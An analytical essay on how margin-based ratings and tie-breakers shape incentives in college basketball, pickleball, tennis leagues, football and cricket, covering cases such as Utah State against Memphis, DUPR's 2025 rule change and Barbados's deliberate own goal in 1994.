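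The correction for opponents dealt with much of the North Carolina State problem, but the 2020 change also removed the only cap. The NCAA has not published its formula, so this example uses a simplified one. Suppose the eight weak teams were 15 points per 100 possessions worse than average. A 35.9-point win in 68 possessions is a raw efficiency of about +53, and subtracting 15 leaves +38. The correction subtracts the same 15 whether the favourite wins by 20 or by 50, so every extra point still raises the result by as much as before.

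In the NCAA's own explainer, *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?*, McGuire (2025) writes of the NET, "Scoring margin is not a factor." This is true only in the sense that the NET divides the margin by the number of possessions before using it. The division stops fast-playing teams from getting extra credit for games with more possessions, so a 20-point win counts for more in a slow game than in a fast one, but it doesn't limit the credit for a blowout.

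### Starters, substitutes and the shot clock

McGuire calls it a misconception that running up the score improves a team's ranking, because the NET measures efficiency, which coaches want anyway. The NCAA is more candid in its answers to common questions about the women's NET for 2025–26. It says that on offence a team wants to score on every possession, "the more points the better", and that counting every possession over a whole season reduces the effect of any unnatural play. The NCAA called such play unlikely in the 2023–24 version but dropped that word from the newer one.

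Several women's coaches, however, told reporters in early 2025 that the NET affects their decisions. In The Next (2025), Seton Hall's Tony Bozzella said that a team 25 points ahead used to bring on substitutes and hold the ball for 15 seconds before shooting. Under the NET, he said, coaches leave their starters in longer and are "trying to score quicker." Columbia's Megan Griffith said that any coach who denied considering the NET would be lying, especially one whose team was near the cutoff.

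Leaving the starters in should work. Shooting sooner is less likely to, because it gives both teams more possessions. A team that outscores its opponent by 0.4 points per possession has a net efficiency of +40 whether the game has 65 possessions or 75. A quicker pace would help only a little, and only if the NET pools the whole season's possessions, so that a faster rout gets slightly more weight. Bozzella may well be right that coaches do this, but some of them may have misunderstood the formula, as Kansas State would have if it was padding its score for the BCS computers in 1998. Bozzella said nobody could tell him whether the NET stopped counting the margin at 25 points.

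Other coaches described resisting the incentive. Baylor's Nicki Collen rested her starters for nearly all of the fourth quarter at Colorado, and a 38-point lead shrank to 22. She was thinking about the next opponent, and said afterwards that she wished she had considered the NET "a little bit". Colorado's JR Payne was unhappy to hear that her team had risen from 65th to 57th the day after beating Arizona State by 35 points. She thought rewarding blowouts could take away young players' chance to play.

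Men's coaches were adjusting their tactics in the NET's first season. Buzz Williams of Virginia Tech called a late time-out to set up a play that turned an 11-point defeat into an eight-point one, and linked the decision to the scoring margin, according to Busting Brackets' *NCAA Basketball* (2019). On3's *How the NCAA's analytic formulas allow college basketball teams to game the* reports that some coaches have become less willing to give walk-ons, players without scholarships, their usual minute or two at the end of a rout.

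This is all testimony, which is good evidence that coaches know about the incentive and that some act on it, but it can't show how much the game as a whole has changed. No published study appears to compare how long starters stayed in during blowouts, or how quickly leading teams shot, before and after the NET. A fairly good test is possible because the men's game switched in 2018 and the women's in 2020, so for two seasons only the men had the new incentive. If the NET changed how teams play, men's starters should have begun to stay in longer during blowouts in those two seasons, with no similar change among women's starters.

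### Utah State against Memphis

The clearest admission came from Utah State's home game against Memphis on February 14, 2026. Utah State led 86–73 with 1:59 left, according to The Daily Memphian (2026), and won 99–75. Memphis's coach, Penny Hardaway, had put in his substitutes, but Utah State's coach, Jerrod Calhoun, kept most of his starters on the court. They scored six points in the last 30 seconds, when they could have run out the clock, according to Roundtable. One of the final baskets was a windmill dunk by MJ Collins.

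Hardaway was visibly upset in the handshake line. "You can't keep scoring the ball," he said on the radio afterwards, and told Utah State to show more class. In Sports Illustrated's *Utah State head coach Jerrod Calhoun explains decision to run up score*, Calhoun said of the last two baskets that "we would not have scored if this was a normal circumstance". Utah State had won 22 of its 25 games, but it belonged to a smaller conference and struggled to get strong teams to play it. Calhoun thought a team from a big conference could lose 12 or 13 games and still qualify, while Utah State could lose perhaps five. He blamed the rules of the selection committee and of two private ratings, KenPom and Torvik. He also said a Memphis assistant coach, an old friend, had told him he would have done the same.

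Calhoun's explanation is much stronger evidence than a lopsided score, because he said which points he would not otherwise have scored, and why. He had a reason to blame the ratings, since he was answering a charge of bad sportsmanship, but his explanation was detailed and unflattering.

He was wrong about the Torvik rating, though. It leaves out everything that happens after a game is mathematically decided, as McGuire explains in *Breaking down the NCAA Division I Men's and Women's Basketball Committees' selection*. The dunk came with seconds left and the lead already above 20, so it would not have affected that rating.

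Torvik's rule has good statistical support. An analysis on Ken Pomeroy's site, KenPom, used pairs of teams that met twice to test whether scoring in the last five minutes of the first game helped predict the margin in the second. It did when the first game was close, but the correlation was zero when one team led by 18 to 23 points with five minutes left. Counting points scored in that situation gives coaches a reason to keep their starters in, and appears to add no information about the two teams.

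### What a late basket is worth

On3 argues that coaches are fighting over very little, since one possession is a tiny part of a season. The arithmetic mostly supports this. Two extra points in a 68-possession game raise a team's net efficiency for that game by 2.9 points per 100 possessions, but they raise its average over 31 games by only about 0.09.

Whether 0.09 matters depends on how far apart the teams are. The NCAA publishes the NET only as ranks, so the gaps near the cutoff aren't public, but we can estimate them. The men's committee treats the team ranked 45th as typical of the cutoff. If 360 teams' efficiencies follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 points per 100 possessions, the average gap between neighbours at 45th place is 12 / (360 × 0.206), or 0.16, where 0.206 is the approximate height of the standard normal curve at that rank. The gap would be 0.13 with a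 standard deviation of 10 and 0.20 with one of 15.

| Extra points | Change in 31-game average, per 100 possessions | Approximate effect for a team ranked 45th |
|---|---|---|
| One two-point basket | 0.09 | half a place |
| Two such baskets | 0.19 | one place |
| 20 points in one game | 0.95 | six places |
| 15 points in each of eight games | 5.7 | rises to about 19th |

These figures exaggerate the effect on the NET, because efficiency is only one of its two components. Nobody outside the NCAA knows how much weight efficiency gets. The figures suggest that Utah State's last two baskets were worth about one place at most. A gain that small hardly justifies a public quarrel, but a coach who believes that one place could decide the season may still want it.

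In the last row, though, a team that starts 70th would rise to about 33rd, from outside the tournament to fairly safely inside. Gaining fifteen points a game by running up the score seems plausible, since Collen's team lost 16 points of its margin by resting its starters for most of one quarter.

Rick Nixon, an NCAA spokesman, correctly told The Next that no team would have 32 games in which it could run up the score, but on these numbers a team needs only eight such games.

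A lopsided score also hurts the losing team's ranking. In January 2025 Bozzella's Seton Hall team lost by 60 points at Connecticut and fell from 57th to 71st. Several of his players had flu, he had substituted heavily to protect his stars for the next game, and he thought he could have kept the margin to 40. By the table's arithmetic, the extra 20 points were worth about six places, although the table uses a spread assumed for the men's game. Some of the 14-place drop would have happened anyway, and ranks also move when other teams play. The same caution applies to Colorado's eight-place rise.

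### Scheduling weak opponents

In the NET's first season, a team could improve its ranking by scheduling bad opponents and beating them by the expected margin. Bleacher Report predicted that more teams would copy North Carolina State. But the Pac-12, whose members had done poorly in the 2019 selection, began requiring a better average NET ranking from their non-conference opponents, according to Busting Brackets.

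Since 2020, an expected blowout should not benefit a team if the correction for opponents is accurate. To benefit, a team has to win by more than the correction allows for, which is easiest against a weak opponent. The NCAA warns in its 2025–26 answers that the women's committee will take note of teams "scheduling 'down' to increase efficiencies", which suggests that the correction has not removed the whole advantage.

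Nothing suggests that Harvard's women chose opponents to raise their NET ranking in the 2024–25 season, though their results look like an example of it. They finished third in the Ivy League, lost twice to Princeton and played the weakest schedule in the league, but they also won games by 60, 56 and 52 points. The Next reported that they were 37th in the NET just before the selection, 11 places above Princeton. The 56-point win came against Yale, which Harvard has to play every year, and Harvard may simply have been better than its record against Princeton showed.

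The men's rankings of December 2025 showed a similar pattern. CBS Sports' *First college basketball NET rankings released by NCAA* noted that Indiana was 11th although its opponents' average rank was 267th. Indiana had the fourth-best scoring margin in the country. Teams had played only about seven games each by then, so the NET had little evidence for judging opponents, and the NCAA says its early rankings contain more outliers.

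### The committee's other measures

The committee uses the NET to sort each team's wins and losses into four quadrants, by the opponent's rank and the site of the game, rather than simply taking the highest-ranked teams. For men, a home win over the 30th-ranked team falls in the top quadrant, and one over the 31st falls in the second. A late basket that moves a team by one place can therefore change the quadrant of another team's win over it.

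The men's committee sees six other ratings. The NCAA divides them into predictive measures, which estimate how good a team is, and results-based measures, which rate what it has achieved. The table is based on McGuire's descriptions.

| Measure | NCAA's category | Use of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| KenPom | predictive | yes, per possession |
| Torvik | predictive | yes, until the game is decided |
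| Basketball Power Index | predictive | yes |
| KPI | results-based | yes, through each team's share of the points |
| Strength of Record | results-based | only to rate opponents |
| Wins Above Bubble | results-based | only to rate opponents |

Wins Above Bubble, or WAB, is the newest of the results-based measures. The men's committee adopted it for 2024–25 and the women's committee a year later. It compares a team's wins with the number a team on the edge of qualifying would expect from the same schedule. If such a team would beat a certain opponent 95% of the time, a win adds 0.05 and a loss subtracts 0.95. If the chance of winning is 30%, a win adds 0.70 and a loss subtracts 0.30. The chair of the men's committee said that this holds "whether you win by a single point or by 30", as Worlock (2024) reports in *NCAA Division I Men's Basketball Committee discusses team evaluation process*.

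WAB takes its estimates of opponents' strength from the NET, so margins affect how it rates a team's opponents, but the team itself gets credit only for winning. The BCS could have done the same in 2002 instead of banning scores altogether. WAB and the NET can rank a team quite differently. In December 2025, Indiana was 11th in the NET and 33rd in WAB.

The change probably matters more for women. Before WAB, the NET was the only computer ranking their committee had, and its team sheets still don't include the private ratings. The NCAA also finds a wider gap between the best teams and the rest in the women's game than in the men's, which gives the best women's teams more chances to win by 50. But committee members can still see the scores, and one of their official criteria is whether a team was competitive in its losses.

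A high NET ranking has never guaranteed a place in the tournament. The men's committee left out North Carolina State in 2019. In 2024 the women's committee left out Penn State, ranked 27th, and Washington State, ranked 29th, presumably because of their modest records. But it admitted every other team in the top 40, including Arizona, which ranked 35th with a 17–15 record. Coaches of teams near the cutoff have good reason to think their ranking matters, but they can't easily tell how much. WAB had been in use for more than a year when Utah State kept scoring against Memphis. The last two baskets couldn't improve the team's WAB, but they could still improve its NET and KenPom ratings, so Calhoun had a reason to want them.

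## Pickleball and tennis rate players against an expected score

The NET corrects a basketball team's margin for the strength of its opponent. The Dynamic Universal Pickleball Rating, or DUPR, does something similar for individual players after every match. It is the main rating in pickleball, a paddle sport that amateurs mostly play in doubles, and it runs from 2 to 8. The company behind it, also called DUPR, counted two million rated players by August 2026, according to My Pickleball Connect's *How DUPR works*. Many tournaments use the rating to decide which divisions a player can enter. A player rated 3.75 can typically enter the 3.50 to 3.99 division or a harder one, but not an easier one.

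On July 8, 2025, DUPR (2025) announced that it would adjust ratings by comparing the points a side scored with its expected score, which the company calculates from the players' ratings. A side that scores less than expected loses rating even if it wins, and its opponents gain. Until then, winners' ratings had always gone up and losers' had always gone down.

Before the July change, DUPR could already count a big win for more than a narrow one. An earlier version had compared results with expectations, as the July version did, and DUPR's *Progress Report* (2024) introduced "win intensity" as a first step towards counting points again. Six months before July, *Enhancing Accuracy*, by the company's lead data scientist (Carpenter, 2025), described a refinement of that formula. The July change removed the guarantee that a win would never lower a player's rating.

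### The favourite's incentives during a game

In DUPR's example, a doubles team expected to win 11–3 wins only 11–8, so its rating falls. In a singles example, a player rated 3.5 is expected to lose 11–5 to a player rated 4.0 but loses 11–9, so the loser's rating rises.

DUPR hasn't published its formula, but we can use a simple model to see what the favourite has at stake as the game goes on. Suppose the favourite wins each point with probability 11/14, which makes 11–3 the average result. The model ignores the rules that a side must usually win by two and that, in traditional scoring, only the serving side can score.

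| Score, favourite first | Chance of winning | Chance of finishing 11–3 or better | Opponents' average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 99.8% | 65% | 3.0 |
| 9–2 | over 99.9% | 88% | 2.5 |
| 6–3 | 99.9% | 30% | 4.4 |
| 6–6 | 97% | 0% | 7.4 |

At 6–3 the favourite is almost certain to win, and under a win-only rating it could relax. Under DUPR's rule it has to win the next five points just to keep its rating. At 6–6 it will still probably win, but its rating will fall even if it wins 11–6, though by less than if it wins 11–9.

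Because the game ends at 11, the favourites can't run up the score as Utah State did. They can only deny their opponents points, for instance by hitting every ball to the weaker opponent and saving new shots for practice. Underdogs trailing 2–9 have a reason to keep trying, since each extra point helps their rating. But DUPR limits how far one match can move a rating, as Carpenter told Forbes, so beyond some score further points stop counting.

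In this model, an accurately rated favourite beats the expected score in 45% of games, matches it in 20% and falls short in 35%. The shortfalls are less frequent than the gains but larger, since 11–0 is only three points better than expected and 11–8 is five points worse, so the two balance on average. But the player's rating still drops after about one win in three, even though it was accurate.

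### What the old rule rewarded

DUPR explained the change more fully on October 30, in *Request a Review of Your Rating* (2025). Under the old rule, it said, any win raised a player's rating, so players who regularly chose weaker opponents ended up with inflated ratings, while those who took on stronger opponents saw little rise in their ratings even as they improved.

This explanation is incomplete. Win-only Elo also raises a player's rating after every win, but playing weak opponents gains the player nothing on average, because rare large losses cancel out frequent small gains. On the chess scale, a player with a 99% chance of winning gains 0.16 of a point for a win and loses 15.84 for a defeat. If the system gave at least half a point for any win, the same player would gain an average of 0.34 of a point per game, or 34 points over 100 games, without getting any better.

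If DUPR is right about the inflation, its old formula probably raised ratings too much for easy wins. A minimum change per match would have that effect. Carpenter told Forbes in August 2025 that DUPR had both a minimum and a maximum change, but we don't know whether the old formula had a minimum. DUPR's October statement doesn't include figures for how inflated the ratings were.

### Complaints and match counts

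DUPR acknowledged three complaints in October. Players disliked losing rating after a win, some strong players were reluctant to enter tournaments in case their ratings fell, and people thought tournaments were shrinking. Right after the change, Weaver had already reported a growing worry related to the second complaint, that good teams would refuse to play weaker ones, in *Win or Lose, Your DUPR Rating Could Now Take a Hit*.

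DUPR (2025) answered the first complaint well in a set of replies from July 9. It said that its rating is a measurement and not a reward, and that all ratings would drift upwards if nobody's rating fell after a match. It told the strong players that inflated ratings would take time to settle, and encouraged them to look for equally strong opponents. It also asked tournament directors to enforce minimum ratings in the upper divisions.

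It rejected the third complaint on the grounds that players were now uploading 430,000 matches a month, up 45% from about 297,000 in January 2025. (The statement puts January three months before the change, but it was six months before.) These counts include club nights, leagues and casual games as well as tournaments, so they can't show whether tournament entries fell.

Much of the rise may reflect new players. DUPR had 500,000 users in January 2024 and a million by August 2025. At that pace, the number of users would have grown by about 39% between January and October 2025, so matches per user would have risen by only about 4%.

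Strong players are also too few for the total to show how their play changed. In a large sample of tournament players, 6.8% had ratings of 5.0 or higher. If such players supplied 7% of January's matches and then halved their play, the monthly total would drop by about 10,000, which is easy to miss in a total that rose by 133,000. DUPR could settle the question by comparing how often players above, say, 4.5 entered open tournaments before and after July, and checking whether players below 4.5 changed in the same way.

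### When avoiding weaker opponents pays

DUPR's chief executive, Tito Machado, told Forbes that players no longer had any incentive to "play down to improve your rating". In the July replies, the company also said strong players still had a reason to play, since either side can gain rating in any match. The system is meant to ensure that players gain nothing by choosing or avoiding weak opponents. This works only if the expected scores are right on average for the players involved and both sides try as hard as they did in the games that produced their ratings.

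The assumption of equal effort looks doubtful, because people have decent reasons to ease off against weaker players, such as saving energy for the next match or giving a beginner an enjoyable game. Carpenter told Forbes that the expected score is roughly 11–5 when the ratings are half a point apart, and close to 11–2 when they are nearly a full point apart. Suppose a 5.0 player can beat 4.0 players 11–2 but eases off and wins 11–5, which implies a gap of only half a point. If other matches keep the opponents at 4.0, the stronger player's rating will drift towards 4.5 even though they haven't got any worse. Someone who eases off against weaker players but tries hard against equals therefore does gain by avoiding the weaker ones.

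The expected scores may also be wrong for some pairs. DUPR rates a doubles team by averaging the two partners' ratings, so a 5.0 player with a 4.0 partner counts the same as two 4.5s. But opponents can aim most of their shots at the weaker player. If uneven pairs do worse than their average suggests, a strong player's rating will drop from playing with weaker friends. DUPR could test this, and its expected scores in general, by publishing the average score for each kind of pairing next to the predicted score.

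DUPR did not adjust existing ratings when it changed the formula, so a player whose rating was inflated under the old rule could expect it to fall in almost any match. That is a reason to stop playing, but not a particular reason to avoid weak opponents. By Carpenter's figures, the expected margin grows by six points as the rating gap widens from 0 to 0.5, but by only three as it widens from 0.5 to 1. A player overrated by 0.2 would therefore fall about 2.4 points short of the expected margin against someone with the same rating, but only about 1.2 points short against someone rated 0.8 lower.

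DUPR argued in October that many of the vocal complainers cared more about protecting their ratings than about accuracy. This may well be true of some of them. If their ratings were inflated, not playing protected those ratings and kept the errors in the system. DUPR's main defence is a reliability score, shown beside the rating, which falls when a player is inactive. The company encourages clubs to require a reliability score of at least 60% for leagues and tournaments.

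My Pickleball Connect now advises players who qualify for two divisions to enter the harder one, because a close loss there raises a player's rating, while a comfortable win in the easier division doesn't. This advice is wrong if the expected scores are accurate, since a player is then as likely to fall short of the expected score against strong opponents as against weak ones. But players who believe the advice will seek out stronger opponents, who have their own reasons to avoid weaker players.

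### The 2026 Reset

In spring 2026 DUPR offered players a second rating, based only on matches between March 16 and May 31. It cost $34.99 and required at least eight matches, not counting any that players reported themselves (DUPR, 2026). Afterwards each player kept the higher of the two ratings. The Dink's *DUPR Launches DUPR Reset* quotes Machado as saying that players wanted a rating that showed "who they are today".

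My Pickleball Connect's *DUPR Reset results* (2026) reports the company's figures, which show that participants played more than 400,000 matches, with 53% of participants finishing with a higher rating and 47% keeping their original. For 90% of participants, the Reset rating was within 0.3 of the original. The site concludes that the ratings were accurate all along. The small changes suggest that few ratings were badly wrong, but keeping the higher of two estimates introduces its own error.

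If no participant had improved and the two ratings differed only by luck, about half of the Reset ratings would still come out higher. Because players keep the higher rating, only the lucky gains would count, and the average would rise. The actual share with a higher Reset rating was close to half, at 53%, although the other 47% may include people who never finished eight matches. If the differences follow a normal curve with 90% of them within 0.3, their standard deviation is 0.18, and taking the higher rating raises the average participant's rating by 0.4 × 0.18, or about 0.07.

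That 0.07 is small, and some of it surely reflects real improvement. But it is the upward drift that DUPR had warned about in July 2025, and later matches won't remove it, because when an overrated participant falls short of an expected score, the excess rating passes to the opponents.

The Reset also temporarily protected participants from the rule they had complained about. Their ratings kept changing during the window, but at the end DUPR erased any net loss since registration. A player with an inflated rating could enter tournaments for up to 11 weeks without risking that rating. For anyone who registered after March 16, the original rating was the one they held on the day they registered, so it made sense to sign up just after a good run. DUPR did not let anyone use the Reset to get a lower rating.

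### Tennis players who want a lower rating

A lower rating can help a player by letting them into an easier division. The United States Tennis Association (USTA) runs amateur team leagues at levels such as 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, using its National Tennis Rating Program (NTRP). The USTA (2026) explains that a 3.5 player can be rated anywhere from 3.01 to 3.50, and that a player at 3.49 would typically beat one at 3.01 by 6–0, 6–0. After each match, the USTA compares the score with the expected one and adjusts a hidden rating, which can fall after a win or rise after a loss. Universal Tennis' *FAQ* says that its separate rating system compares the percentage of games a player wins with the expected percentage.

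In *The Incentive Problem Hidden Inside NTRP Ratings*, Merklin (2026) explains why some players would rather not move up. A higher rating can feel like a punishment to them because they may have to leave their team and may find few matches at the next level.

An expected-score rule lets players keep their ratings low while still winning. Suppose a tennis player near the top of the 3.5 level should beat an opponent 6–2, 6–2 but wins 6–4, 6–4. The team gets its win and the player's rating falls. Under a win-only rating, the player could lower it only by losing matches, which would hurt the team. Pickleball players also had to lose matches to lower their ratings before DUPR's 2025 change, but now they can win a medal with a string of 11–8 scores and still see their ratings fall. My Pickleball Connect nevertheless counts the change as a defence against players who hold their ratings down, because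 they now have to give away points in match after match.

Players lose even less by holding back once the team result is settled. In the main USTA leagues, a team match consists of five individual matches, and the first team to win three wins the team match. Merklin heard about a team at a recent Texas championship that qualified for the national finals by winning its first three. The standard of play on the two remaining courts reportedly collapsed, and tennis insiders tend to suspect rating management in such cases. Merklin wasn't there, and points out that the players may just have been tired or lost interest on a very hot day. No single bad score can prove that someone held back, because it can always have an innocent cause.

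Most players don't move up in the yearly update. About 12.5% of 3.0 players and 7% of 3.5 players moved up at the end of 2025, according to *Analyzing 2025 USTA NTRP year-end ratings* (2025). These figures don't show how many others would have moved up if they had won by more.

### How tennis polices low ratings

The USTA publishes only each player's level, once a year, and keeps the rating in hundredths secret. It cites privacy and the players' experience, but secrecy also makes it harder for players to keep their ratings just below a limit. Other websites sell or publish estimates, which the USTA calls inaccurate.

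The USTA automatically gives players a strike when their hidden rating goes too far above the limit for their level, and disqualifies them from that level after three strikes. In the Eastern section, which includes New Jersey and Long Island, the matches that produced the strikes then count as losses. The USTA doesn't warn players after the first or second strike, so they can't easily tell when to start holding back.

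The check applies mainly to players who chose their own starting level or won an appeal for a lower one. With a few exceptions, it doesn't apply to players whose level comes from a computer rating based on past matches, but people at the Texas championship accused these players of managing their ratings for years. The check also relies on scores, so a self-rated player who keeps every win close may never get a strike.

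The USTA relies on complaints to catch deliberate losing. Its suspension table gives two to four points for failing to try to win, and a player who collects ten within 12 months is suspended for three months, so a suspension would take at least three proven offences. Reporting a false score brings 24 points and a suspension of at least a year. A player who wants a lower rating is much safer losing real games than inventing a score, because the USTA can check a score with the opponent, but a missed shot doesn't prove that the player meant to lose.

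Some newer rules reduce what a player can gain from a low rating, without requiring anyone to judge whether the player was trying. In its 2026 league regulations, the USTA (2026) stopped players who had reached sectional or national championships in its main adult leagues from appealing to a lower level. For one national competition, the Eastern section lets at most three members of a team that reached a national championship the year before play together again at the same level.

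In a follow-up, *Managing NTRP as a Complex System* (2026), Merklin argues that officials can manage the problem by looking for patterns and adapting, though they will never perfect the system. The USTA already has the data to compare how players perform against their expected scores before and after the team result is settled, separating those near the top of their level from those in the middle. Heat and boredom should affect both groups about equally. If players near the top lost noticeably more games once the result was settled, that would be much better evidence of rating management than anything spectators can see courtside.

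## League tables decided by goal difference or run rate

Many tournaments award points for wins and draws, and use margins only to separate teams that are equal on points. The team with the better goal difference then finishes higher. A team's goal difference is the goals it has scored in all its matches minus the goals it has conceded.

A least-squares rating rises by the same small amount for each extra point of margin, but in a league table an extra goal matters only if it moves the team up a place, which may mean promotion. Suppose a team is level on points with a rival that has finished its matches with a goal difference four better. The team's next three goals don't change its place, the fourth levels the goal difference, the fifth puts the team ahead, and the sixth adds nothing. The value of a goal is the value of the higher place multiplied by the chance that this goal decides who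 gets it. That chance is small for every goal early in a season, but in the last minutes of the last match the players often know exactly which goal they need.

### 79–0 and 67–0 in Nigeria

In July 2013, four amateur clubs met in the Nigerian city of Bauchi to play for promotion to the lowest professional division. DW's *Suspicious scoreline scandal* (2013) reports that Plateau United Feeders and Police Machine each won their first match 2–0 and then drew 0–0 with each other. They were therefore level on points and goal difference with one match left, and if both won, the bigger win would earn promotion. They played those last matches at the same time, against the other two clubs.

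Plateau United Feeders and Police Machine each needed to score one more goal than the other, so neither had a fixed target and both had a reason to keep scoring as long as their opponents let them. Feeders beat Akurba 79–0 and Police Machine beat Babayaro 67–0, leaving them with goal differences of +81 and +69 respectively.

The first reports put the half-time scores at 7–0 and 6–0. According to the later account in the Star-Advertiser's *Suspicious scores*, Police Machine led only 2–0 at half-time, so it scored 65 goals in the second half, or one every 42 seconds, which no team can do against opponents who are trying to stop it. Akurba's captain, whom the Nigeria Football Federation named as one of the organisers, scored three own goals.

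The federation banned the players, coaches and referees for life and the four clubs for ten years. Its committee concluded that the contest for first place led to the fixing, and MyJoyOnline quotes its finding that none of the teams disputed that the defeats were intentional. These findings make the link to the tie-breaker unusually secure. The committee found no evidence of payment, so we don't know why the losers agreed. But a club with almost no chance of promotion is hardly worse off for losing by 79 than by seven.

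Much the same thing happened in Sierra Leone in 2022. Kahunla Rangers and Gulf FC were level on points before their last matches. Kahunla led 2–0 at half-time and won 95–0, while Gulf led 7–1 and won 91–1. MyJoyOnline reported that the referee of Gulf's match refused to officiate the second half and was replaced. The country's football association annulled both results and opened an investigation. Kahunla's chief executive condemned his own team, while the opposing team's general manager said he knew of no manipulation.

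### Barbados scores in its own net

The 1994 Caribbean Cup had a rule that drawn matches went to sudden-death extra time, in which the first goal won the match and counted double. Barbados played Grenada on January 27 in the last match of a three-team qualifying group, and only the group winner advanced. The results in RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994* give this table before the match:

| Team | Played | Points | Goals | Goal difference |
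|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | 2–0 | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | 1–2 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | 0–1 | −1 |

Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals to advance. A one-goal win would have left Barbados with a goal difference of 0 and Grenada with +1, so Grenada would have advanced. A two-goal win would have put Barbados on +1 and Grenada on 0.

Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when the score became 2–1. With three minutes left, its defender Sealy deliberately scored an own goal. At 2–2 the match would go to extra time, where a single goal would count as two and give Barbados the two-goal margin it needed.

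This was a good decision. A team that averages 1.5 goals a match has about a 5% chance of scoring in any three minutes, and Barbados had been attacking without success. Extra time gave it roughly an even chance of scoring, less the risk that Grenada would score first. Grenada could now qualify by scoring at either end, because either a 3–2 defeat or a 3–2 win would take it through. According to the legal scholar Simon Gardiner, quoted by Snopes, Sealy saw this coming and went to stand beside Grenada's goalkeeper. Barbados defended both goals until the 90 minutes ended and scored four minutes into extra time. The match ended 3–2 but was recorded in the table as 4–2.

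In The Conversation article *When scoring an own goal is the only way to win*, the economist Liam Lenten blames the double-goal rule for the "horribly weird match". The rule had also increased the margin Barbados needed, because the table recorded Grenada's earlier win over Puerto Rico, decided by one sudden-death goal, as 2–0. If that goal had counted once, a 2–1 win for Barbados would have left the two teams with identical records, and Barbados would not have needed to win by two goals to catch up.

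Barbados gained at Grenada's expense and without its help. Grenada's coach complained that his players "did not even know which direction to attack". FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, which had broken no rule, and the organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament. An own goal is also much clearer evidence of gaming than a late goal against the opponent, because a winning team has no reason to score an equaliser against itself unless the rules reward it.

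### Australia slows down

In one-day cricket, each side bats once, for up to 50 overs of six balls each. *Run rates split the difference* (Ellis, 1999) defines net run rate, the counterpart of goal difference, as the rate at which a team scores runs minus the rate at which it concedes them. A side that is all out counts as having used its full 50 overs. The team batting second stops as soon as it passes the other side's total, so it can increase its winning margin only by getting there sooner.

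At the 1999 World Cup, three teams from each group of six advanced to a second stage, the Super Six. Pakistan was sure of one place in Group B. On May 30, Australia played West Indies, and New Zealand was due to play Scotland, the weakest team in the group, the next day. Subtracting the Australia–West Indies match from the totals that Ramamurthy (1999), in *Can New Zealand Qualify?*, published that evening gives the position beforehand:

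| Team | Played | Points | Net run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Indies | 4 | 6 | +0.885 |
| Australia | 4 | 4 | +0.766 |
| New Zealand | 4 | 4 | +0.001 |

If Australia and New Zealand both won, as seemed likely once Australia had bowled West Indies out for 110, all three teams would have six points and the one with the lowest net run rate would go out. Australia had reason to want West Indies to qualify rather than New Zealand, because teams carried into the Super Six the points they had won against other qualifiers. Australia had lost to New Zealand, so it would take two points forward if West Indies qualified with it and none if New Zealand did.

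Australia therefore wanted to win slowly, which would hurt West Indies' run rate less and make it harder for New Zealand to overtake West Indies. But Australia also had to finish ahead of West Indies. *'99 Rewind*, a Cricket Australia article that draws on a book by Andrew Ramsey, puts the limit for doing so at 47 overs and two balls, and the totals confirm it.

| Australia reaches 111 after | Australia's final rate | West Indies' final rate |
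|---|---|---|
| 20 overs | 1.250 | 0.206 |
| 30 overs | 0.986 | 0.354 |
| 40 overs, 4 balls (actual) | 0.731 | 0.497 |
| 47 overs, 2 balls | 0.586 | 0.581 |
| 47 overs, 3 balls | 0.582 | 0.583 |

Once the match was safe, Australian captain Steve Waugh and Michael Bevan took 13 overs to score the last 19 runs, while spectators booed or walked out. Waugh later defended the tactic: "I don't know about it being moral, but it was in the rules."

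Australia didn't need its opponents' cooperation, because bowlers can't force a batting side to score. West Indies stood to benefit too, and their captain, Brian Lara, angrily denied that the teams had colluded. The match report in Cricinfo's *Australia v West Indies* (2000) says "there was no need for it", because both captains understood the tactics.

The plan failed. New Zealand passed Scotland's 121 in 17 overs and five balls (CricInfo, 1999) and knocked West Indies out. New Zealand finished with a net run rate of 0.575 and West Indies with 0.497 (ESPNcricinfo, *ICC World Cup 1999*). Australia could have kept West Indies above 0.575 by delaying its win further, but only if it won on one of three balls: the last of the 47th over or the first two of the 48th. Even that might not have worked, because New Zealand played a day later, knew its target, and would have needed to win at most two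 balls sooner than it did.

Australia then tied its semi-final against South Africa and advanced because it had finished higher in the Super Six, again on net run rate. ESPNcricinfo's tournament review calls net run rate a "vile technicality" and suggests bonus points for large wins instead. Bonus points would be easier for spectators to follow, but they have thresholds too, so a team one run short of a bonus would have the same reason to chase it, and its opponent could have the same reason to concede it.

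### Tactics that nobody notices

We know about these matches because the scores were absurd or the players' intentions were obvious. If a team needs to win by four and gets a little help turning 3–0 into 4–0, the result looks ordinary. So the three cases show that a tie-breaker can change how people play, including people who would never take a bribe, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

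Some rugby competitions give bonus points for scoring heavily or for the size of a win. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) describes a study of the last eight minutes of Super Rugby matches, which found that these bonuses changed how teams played, in ways the administrators liked. So teams respond to thresholds in routine matches as well as in scandals, and the response can be harmless or even welcome.

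Football researchers could run a similar test on final-round matches in which one team leads by two or three goals. They could compare late scoring when another goal would change a team's place in the table with late scoring when it wouldn't. More goals in the first group would be evidence that the chance to change places affects scoring, but not evidence of collusion, since a team that needs a goal may attack harder. Own goals and unusually weak defending by teams with nothing at stake would be more suspicious.

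### Ranking level teams by their own matches

The main alternative is to compare teams level on points first by their results against each other. UEFA, European football's governing body, usually does this, using points, then goal difference, then goals scored, and counting only the matches between those teams. FIFA's rules for the 2022 World Cup qualifiers put overall goal difference first. The case for the head-to-head rule is that a team shouldn't finish above a rival that beat it just because it scored more goals against a weak team.

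A head-to-head tiebreaker wouldn't have settled any of the three cases above. The two Nigerian clubs had drawn 0–0 with each other. In the Caribbean group, each team had beaten one of the others. When all the teams in a group of three are level on points, head-to-head records and overall goal difference give the same ranking. The 1999 World Cup already used head-to-head results first, but Australia, West Indies and New Zealand had each beaten one of the other two, so those results couldn't separate them.

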